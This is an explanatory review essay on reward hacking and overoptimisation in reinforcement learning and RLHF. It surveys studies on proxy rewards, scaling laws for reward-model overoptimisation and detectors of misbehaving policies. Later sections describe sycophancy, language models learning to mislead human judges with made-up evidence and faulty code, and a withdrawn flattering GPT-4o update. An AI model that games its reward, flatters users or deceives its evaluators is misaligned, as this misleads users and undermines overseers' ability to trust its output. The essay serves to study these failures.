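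The grasping hand experiment was for years the standard example of a policy misleading its labellers. Krakovna and colleagues credit it to the 2017 paper on human preferences, Casper and colleagues write as though Krakovna's team had run it, and Ngo and colleagues credit OpenAI researchers. A reader who followed the citations could easily mistake this one experiment for several independent findings.

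The older vocabulary is also used in debates about plans that mix the two kinds of reward. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to a proposal in which an AI system would learn from signals in its environment, while user feedback adjusted how the reward function selected and combined those signals. The post argues that the plan will not work, starting with specification gaming. The early cases are directly relevant to the environmental signals, which are measurements much like a game score. They are much less informative about whether user feedback, the part of the plan meant to deal with misalignment, would correct the reward quickly enough.

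### What the critics claim

In 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control", one of the best-known critiques. Steven Byrnes reports in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argue that developers have much more control over an AI system than anyone has over another person, because developers can adjust its network directly, choose everything it experiences in training, return it to an earlier state and run as many experiments as they like. They also expect each generation of controllable systems to help control the next. Pope and Belrose argue that the feared outcome is unlikely, but they don't accuse anyone of reasoning from the boat to chatbots.

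Byrnes objected that this reasoning may not carry over to AI that keeps learning while in use, as a brain does. A person can lie in bed thinking about string theory and work out something important without any new information, so controlling what a system observes may give little control over what it learns. Byrnes also argued that earlier tests would become less reliable as the system changed. Belrose replied that she would "flatly deny" that the argument depended on future AI resembling a language model, and that developers could include continued learning in their experiments. Optimists had accused the early forecasters of generalising from one kind of system to another, and here a pessimist makes the same charge against the optimists.

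In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks raised a concern specific to learned rewards. A system trained on human evaluations may learn to produce what looks good to the evaluators instead of what they want. Pope and Belrose had emphasised how easily neural networks learn human values, but Marks argued that this would not help if the reward consistently favoured looking good over being good. He allowed that stopping training before the system learns to deceive its evaluators might avoid the problem, though he wanted a stronger case that its good behaviour would be robust by then. His argument uses no hand-coded cases. Belrose replied to Byrnes's objections in the same discussion but did not address this one.

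Other critics on AI safety forums come closer to making the charge. They object to treating the boat as a preview of a future AI that deliberately tries to increase its own reward. Training directly reinforced the boat for going in circles, whereas the imagined AI would have to develop an interest in reward itself by generalising from its training in an unexpected way. The critics say that evidence for one is not evidence for the other just because both are called "reward hacking". They reject Bostrom's claim about wireheading for similar reasons. They point out that in the algorithms commonly used for language models, reward determines how training changes the network, but this does not mean the network will want reward. Defenders of Bostrom answer that he had in mind systems that keep learning and plan for long-term results, and that some algorithms do search for actions with high predicted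 reward.

The critics are right about the boat, since nothing in that case suggests that the policy understood or cared about its score. But they group the cases by what caused the behaviour, while the charge is about where the reward came from. The grasping hand belongs with the boat in their grouping, because training directly reinforced it for hovering in front of the camera. Their objection therefore weakens predictions about AI systems that pursue reward for its own sake, but not the simpler prediction that training on a flawed reward, hand-coded or learned, will reinforce whatever that reward scores highly.

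Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the forecasts failed. Some critics argue that if specifying human goals is as laborious and fragile as early writers suggested, it should have been very hard to make GPT-4 helpful. In fact, fairly ordinary human feedback worked well enough. Defenders reply that they never expected chatbots to fail by taking requests too literally. They expect RLHF to break down in systems that act more independently and know more about their own situation, where they think failures will be hard to notice. The critics respond that if a theory is compatible with good behaviour right up to a disaster, that behaviour is not evidence for the theory, and they ask its defenders to say in advance when RLHF will stop working.

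This complaint is different from the charge, which would stand even if every forecast had come true. GPT-4 counts against some forecasts more than others. It is strong evidence against the idea that people must write down a complicated goal in full to convey it to a machine, and it fits Leike and colleagues' suggestion that systems with broad knowledge might need less feedback. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that policies can exploit errors in a reward model, because a chatbot can be helpful in most conversations and still exploit such errors in some.

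Ngo and colleagues accept a milder criticism of the early literature. Citing Bostrom and Russell among others, they say that most earlier writing framed its arguments in abstract terms "without grounding them in modern machine learning techniques", which left it unclear whether the arguments applied to deep learning. They therefore restate the arguments in terms of systems trained with RLHF and look for evidence from such systems, but caution that much of the case remains conjecture.

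## Overoptimisation, the failure both kinds of reward share

By 2022 researchers had measured how performance on the intended goal changes as training pushes a policy harder towards an imperfect reward, which forecasters had previously mostly had to argue about. With both hand-coded and learned rewards, performance on the goal often improved for a while and then got worse, even though the proxy reward kept rising. People often attribute this to Goodhart's law, which describes the pattern but does not explain it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI quote the law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

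### Why a proxy can stop tracking the goal

The simplest explanation is random error. Suppose the proxy score of an answer is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both average zero. Anyone who picks the answers with the highest scores is picking partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, then:

expected quality = proxy score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

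Here V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The proxy increasingly overstates quality as scores rise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of error never makes true quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall in their experiments, so they concluded that another effect was also involved.

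They mainly suspect the kind of error in Dragan's emoji example, where a proxy that is accurate for familiar behaviour fails on unfamiliar behaviour. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, training may produce answers that are far too long.

A proxy can also reward something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Finally, a policy might deliberately manipulate its reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

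Of these explanations, random error seems to depend most on where the reward came from. A reward model picks up noise from the sample of labels it was trained on, while a written rule gives the same score to the same input, although the sensors or tests it relies on may be noisy. The other explanations can apply to any proxy that people developed with ordinary behaviour in mind.

### What the theorem about hackable rewards proves

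Skalse and colleagues define a proxy reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy return while lowering the average true return. A switch that leaves either average unchanged does not count.

This is hard to rule out, as an invented example shows. A robot has three parcels to deliver, and the true reward is the number that arrive. The proxy gives 3 points for delivering all three but only 1 point for delivering two.

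| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all three | 3 | 3 |
| Deliver two | 2 | 1 |
| Deliver none | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: deliver all three or none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the first three policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable over those policies. Adding the coin toss makes it hackable, because the coin toss earns more proxy reward than delivering two parcels but delivers fewer parcels on average. Preventing every such reversal requires putting the two-parcel policy two-thirds of the way up the proxy's scale, where it stands on the true reward's scale. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does.

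That is the idea behind the proof for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the outcome. Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for policies that choose afresh at every step, and for any set of policies that includes every slight variation on at least one of its members. One such set contains all policies that come close to the best possible proxy return, so a designer cannot avoid the result by ignoring policies that do badly on the proxy.

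Skalse and colleagues showed, however, that for a finite list of policies there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. For the first three policies in the table, a proxy that rewarded only a full round would qualify, because it would tie the other two policies instead of reversing their order.

The parcel example also shows why the theorem can't be used to estimate how often hacking occurs in practice. A training algorithm that fully maximised this proxy would deliver all three parcels, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The pair is therefore hackable, even though fully optimising the proxy does no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and counts some reversals that are no cause for worry. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle have solved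 climate change instead, which would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, but training it on dishes would be very unlikely to produce that behaviour.

They still advised developers who use learned rewards to check the resulting policy before using it, instead of trusting the reward. The same advice applies to hand-coded rewards, because the theorem covers them too.

### Hand-coded proxies and more capable policies

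In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policies of different sizes on each. The largest policy had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the policies grew.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger policies |
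|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No fall |
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Sudden fall |
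| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk in place of the cost to the patient | Gradual fall |

In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, only policies above a certain size learned to block the on-ramp. Smaller ones let the self-driving cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. They warn that someone extrapolating from the smaller policies would not have expected it.

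Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies that failed were simply bad ones by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward, both early in training and when the proxy was highest. The correlation was usually lower at the later point but still strongly positive. Among the cases they tested, only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation with the true reward. A designer who tested the other failing proxies by correlation alone could easily have approved them.

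Not every proxy failed. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and normally scores by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

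Pan and colleagues also made policies more capable in ways other than increasing their size. In Riverraid, they varied the length of training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. At first the proxy and the true reward moved together, and then the true reward fell as the proxy rose. In their summary, they list this proxy as harmless, apparently because the summary compares policies by size. But this result is the most similar to the later findings on language models, which also come from following a policy as it moves away from its starting point. In the traffic task, giving the cars finer control of their acceleration left the proxy roughly constant and lowered the true reward.

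Some of the falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. In the glucose task, larger policies reduced the patient's risk but cost more overall because they used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Later studies reversed the roles in this task, with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. The experiments reliably show that optimising one reward can lower another, but whether that is a failure depends on which reward matches what people want.

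### The same pattern with human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, from OpenAI's second summarisation project, tested a learned reward in a similar way, with people as the final judges. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. As the penalty weakened, the labellers liked the policies' summaries more at first and then less. Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation for this result, because the labellers agreed with the researchers in 77 per cent of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

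The project also tried optimising a hand-coded score called ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. As optimisation increased, labellers' preference for the summaries rose and then fell, as it had with the reward model. This is unusually direct evidence that the two kinds of reward share the failure, because the task was the same and people judged both sets of results. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising the reward model gave better summaries than optimising ROUGE, but ROUGE was a fairly weak rule to compare against. Earlier researchers had already criticised it for agreeing poorly with human judgment.

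Tracing a curve precisely takes a great many human comparisons, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with another model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human labels, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

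The gold score rose and then fell, even though every label was correct by the gold model's standard. As in the Atari games with synthetic labels, the failure occurred without any human error.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the gold score. First, the gold model is a fitted reward and can be wrong about what people want. In one published example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" 0.48 and a sentence about potholes 0.55. Second, the set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp as an example of this difference. With real people, both sources of error would be present.

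### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting model. They chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance.

They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Nothing is trained, but choosing from more answers has a similar effect to moving the policy further from its start. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. The formulas for the gold score R are:

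best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The numbers α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gold score has fallen back to zero.

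In an invented case where α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8, when d is 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. Choosing the best of about 147 answers reaches this peak. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises the divergence to 9 nats and d to 3, and the gold score drops to 0.6 even though the proxy score is higher.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero where ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, with a gold score of 1.48. Lowering β to 0.18 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises its gold score to 1.86.

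In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy reward model helped by lowering β, which fell smoothly with model size while α stayed nearly constant. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different labels improved results, but going through the same labels four times did not.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions then held for values up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

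Later work suggests that the curve does not depend on a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms do without one and adjust a language model's probabilities using the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Success was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one, so the ground truth was again an AI's judgement. Correcting for length changed the balance between divergence and success, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

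### Differences in onset and form

Results are mixed on whether more capable policies make the problem worse. In five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, larger policies earned less true reward. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from training, but mainly because it started out better.

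The policies in the two studies had different starting points, as the boat and the chatbot did. A traffic controller's size may determine whether it can learn to exploit the reward by blocking the ramp at all, whereas a language model begins with most of its skill. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, too few to establish a general rule. Still, their result is a reason to doubt later papers that cite Pan and colleagues' experiments as evidence that reward hacking in RLHF gets worse with capability. With direct alignment algorithms, smaller models relied more heavily than larger ones on a simple feature such as length.

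The shape of the decline also differed. Gao and colleagues' curves bend smoothly, while four of the hand-coded cases involved a sudden drop. Learned rewards can also produce sudden drops, as when Atari game scores collapsed for policies trained against frozen reward models. Averaging may partly explain the smooth curves. Each curve combines the results for many prompts, and Gao and colleagues note that scores on a single question don't follow such a clean trend. In the riddle example, the gold score of the selected answer went up, down and up again as n increased. By contrast, a traffic controller manages only one motorway, so a change of strategy affects everything at once.

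### Correcting a rule or learning from scratch

None of these studies tested whether a learned reward would do better than a flawed hand-coded one on the same task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) comes closest. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each task, they compared a reward learned entirely from preferences with a hand-coded proxy that had been corrected using preferences.

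Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, the method discourages any correction. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over changing that of the better one. The researchers reasoned that people who write rewards usually err by giving some behaviour too much reward.

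| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Reward learned from scratch | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | Pays the robot for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Unstable as labels accumulated | Near-optimal with relatively few labels |
| Traffic | Average speed | About as good, but less stable | No significant advantage |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Worse for the same number of labels, and unstable | Significantly better in at least one round |
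| Blood glucose | Puts cost before health | Worse for the same number of labels | Significantly better in at least one round |

The tomato grid shows how a learned reward can fail even when no hand-coded reward is at fault. The true reward counts only the robot's first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which the robot that visited more tomatoes did better, and it had learned to reward every visit. The policy then looped on a single tomato. The labels had no systematic error, yet the learned reward created the same incentive as the hand-coded reward in CoastRunners.

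The results in the other direction are harder to interpret, because the successful method differed from learning from scratch in several ways. Another method in the study isolates the effect of starting from a written reward. It fitted a correction to that reward in the standard way and chose which pairs to label much as the from-scratch method did. It did badly on the tomato grid. The first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way, so the reward model mostly learned from the labels to assign high reward to those tomatoes. Later policies stayed in the same part of the grid and never explored the rest.

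So the written reward was not enough by itself, and the results depended heavily on which behaviours people (in this case a program) compared. Even a reference policy with random settings worked about as well as a sensible one, presumably because it took the robot to other places. But the written reward did contribute something, because when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random function, their method no longer reached near-optimal performance on the grid. They suggest that learning from scratch would be better in that case.

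The study cannot show how learned and hand-coded rewards compare when people do the judging, because a program generated all the labels from the true reward. The labels included some random mistakes, but none of the systematic ones a misled person might make. Doubling the noise, so that a pair labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time would be correct only 75 per cent of the time, noticeably lowered performance on the grid. In the longer training runs mentioned earlier, the glucose policy deteriorated, but the traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved.

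### Defences and their limits

Since performance usually rises before it falls, the obvious defence is to stop near the peak. This works for any reward, but only if the developer knows where the peak is. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs an independent check, such as fresh human judgments of the policy's output, or a reliable formula for predicting the peak.

Gao and colleagues' formulas are a step towards such predictions, but they found that α and β varied less neatly with the number of labels than with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the allowed divergence as a budget and examines how large it should be for a given number of comparisons. The aim is for a developer with few labels to know to stop early, without first going past the peak.

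Another defence is to collect new labels as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply if a developer divided the total distance d into k equal stages and fitted a new reward model for each:

extra gold score = β × d × ln k

With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a policy that travels a distance of 15 against one reward model passes its peak and ends with a gold score of 0.88. If the developer refits the reward model halfway, each stage covers a distance of 7.5 and gains about 1.48, for a total of 2.96. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues had tested. Refitting also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random error, which they associate with α.

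This remedy has no exact counterpart for a hand-coded reward. Running the same rule again later changes nothing, so someone has to rewrite it or, as in the repair study, add a learned correction. If they add a correction, an agent can exploit mistakes in either the rule or the correction.

Developers can also monitor the policy instead of the reward. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing a new policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller policy that people had already found acceptable, and raising an alarm if their choices differed too much. They tested detectors based on several measures of difference on five traffic and pandemic tasks, with 10 to 23 policies in each. A detector scoring 50 per cent would be no better than chance at telling problematic policies from acceptable ones. One detector scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but 45.2 per cent on the pandemic task, and every detector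 scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

A policy may differ from the trusted policy because it is better, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. Pan and colleagues noted that the detector would have to withstand the same optimisation pressure as the reward if developers trained policies to avoid setting it off.

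## Winning the judge's approval without doing the task

Researchers usually check whether a policy has overoptimised its reward by asking people whether its output is still good. This check fails if the policy has learned to produce bad output that people approve of. A policy can't earn a purely hand-coded reward by winning people's approval, because a formula for distance, for example, gives the same number however convincing the robot looks.

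The best-studied form of this problem in language models is sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. For example, a sycophantic model may answer correctly, then apologise and change its answer because the user objects. A model can also mislead people who have no view of their own, for instance by inventing evidence for a wrong answer.

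### Misread labels and mistaken labels

A reward model may rank a bad answer above a good one, even though labellers preferred the good one, because it generalised badly from their choices. The reward for the spinning robot arm went wrong in this way. Alternatively, the labellers may have mistakenly preferred the bad answer, and the reward model reproduces their preference accurately. A developer can tell which error occurred by showing labellers both answers and seeing which one they choose.

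More labels help with misreading, especially labels on the kind of output the reward model got wrong, but they don't correct mistakes that labellers share. Suppose a user repeats a popular myth, and in 60 per cent of comparisons labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. As with the short clips in the invented boat race, further labels only make the estimate of that share more precise, and the fitted reward is still about 0.4 higher for the answer that agrees.

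Asking several people about each pair has a similar limit, because voting reduces individual errors but makes a common mistake more consistent. If each of five people independently picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, their majority picks it 68 per cent of the time. If each picks it only 40 per cent of the time, the majority picks it 32 per cent.

Training can then greatly amplify a mild preference. If the starting model agrees with the myth half the time and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the best policy under the fitted reward agrees 98 per cent of the time, although labellers favoured agreement by only 60 to 40. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases a behaviour if it is overrepresented among high-reward answers.

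They then trace the reward back to the labels, assuming an unlimited supply of labels and a reward model that can represent the labellers' preferences exactly. Under these assumptions, the reward model learns those preferences without error, so any bias towards agreement must come from the labellers. When training pressure is weak, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement, which can differ from the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer agreement.

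In an invented example, nine in ten corrections are dull, and labellers prefer an agreeing answer to these 60 per cent of the time. The tenth is so clear that they prefer an agreeing answer to it only 1 per cent of the time. Labellers prefer agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of preferring it is about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction, because the strong preference for the few clear corrections outweighs the many weak preferences for agreement.

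### What labellers and reward models preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tilt in preference data from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer the labellers had chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

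Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response labellers preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers. The data therefore contained a modest incentive to agree with the user, as well as one to be truthful.

A second experiment came closer to distinguishing errors in the labels from errors in what the reward model learned from them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and graded their difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the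 explained correction higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

The researchers then showed crowd-workers the explained corrections and the falsehoods, with five people judging each pair. Like the reward model, the workers tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. People therefore seem to share part of the reward model's error on hard questions, and more labels from similar people would probably not remove that part. However, the workers had no internet access, and the researchers had picked each falsehood from 4,096 attempts because a reward model scored it highly. The experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can win, but it didn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

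Some of the reward model's errors apparently came from not using information it had about what was true. When the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same model selected more truthful answers.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt the user's wrong answer. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the reward model cannot have been the only cause.

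### Better at convincing than at being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with the full story available and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests.

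The judges approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows the increase in approval and how often judges accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
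| Questions | Reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so they were not being lazy. In a control experiment, when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

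The researchers hand-coded the programming reward because they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. They watched people check programs, found that these people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with a judge's verdict almost as well as two judges agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. Training against a programmed grader can therefore produce work that misleads people, if the grader checks only what a hurried person would check. But training never rewarded the policy for persuading anyone. The policy learned to pass weak tests, and people who relied on similar tests also accepted faulty programs.

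The evidence from the question task is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs. Each story was cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was little to reward except how convincing the argument was.

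They repeated the experiment that used general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy was again close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not enough to cause the original result, and the older language model or its prompts must have contributed. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two rewards. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the result. They also accepted that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

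The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens long inputs. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They said the flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that they had not rewarded deception itself. Their reply is hard to reconcile with the paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments designed to produce misleading models, and does not mention that the reward model lacked the story.

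The measurements of the human judges remain valid, because the judges had the story and still accepted more wrong answers. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a policy. A reward model that isn't given the story can't reliably reproduce the judgments of people who have it, so the question task is poor evidence about mistaken labels in particular.

### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

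On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

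OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. Based on OpenAI's account, the ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Before release, OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the results of its standard tests generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on whether users were pleased. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

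Users may also be worse judges of sycophancy than hired labellers, because users often rate answers that confirm their own beliefs, while labellers usually rate replies to someone else. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that training becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because a person who holds a misconception tends to prefer answers that share it.

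### Where sycophancy enters training

Recent measurements suggest that human approval is only one source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had also been trained to imitate example answers, and some of these had then been trained on preferences.

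The researchers put claims such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly the model initially favoured its own answer over the claimed one, and how much the claim reduced that preference. If a claim reduces the preference by 1.5 units, a model that started with a preference of 1 changes its answer, but a model that started with 2 does not. Counting only changed answers would make the second model seem less influenced, although the claim shifted both equally.

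Every base model already deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. No labeller had rewarded them for this. They presumably learned it from text in which professors are more often right, and some such deference is sensible.

The models' tendency to give in when a user disagreed had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how certain it had been. This was true even of versions trained only to imitate example answers, so the behavior can appear without training on preferences, although the examples may reflect what people like to read.

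Yao and colleagues studied models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their figures may not apply to those. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy depends on how people perceive an answer, but that studies of it do not evaluate those perceptions.

Tests still show that many reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

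*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs of good and flawed answers. In one category, the flawed answer left out caveats that the good answer contained. One reward model preferred the good answer in only 21 per cent of these pairs, while the best of the eight did so in 77 per cent. The tests do not show whether the models learned the wrong thing from correct labels or the labels themselves were mistaken, because the researchers did not ask the original labellers to judge the same answers. But the wide spread suggests that the choice of training data or model matters, and that human error alone does not determine the result.

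### Approval as one more proxy

Formally, this is ordinary misspecification, in which approval is the proxy, correctness is the intended goal, and the policy raises approval without raising correctness. The definitions of reward hacking apply to approval unchanged. Shapira and colleagues' theorem about amplification also holds for any unwanted behaviour and any fixed reward, including a hand-coded one. They bring people into the argument only to explain why the reward favours agreement.

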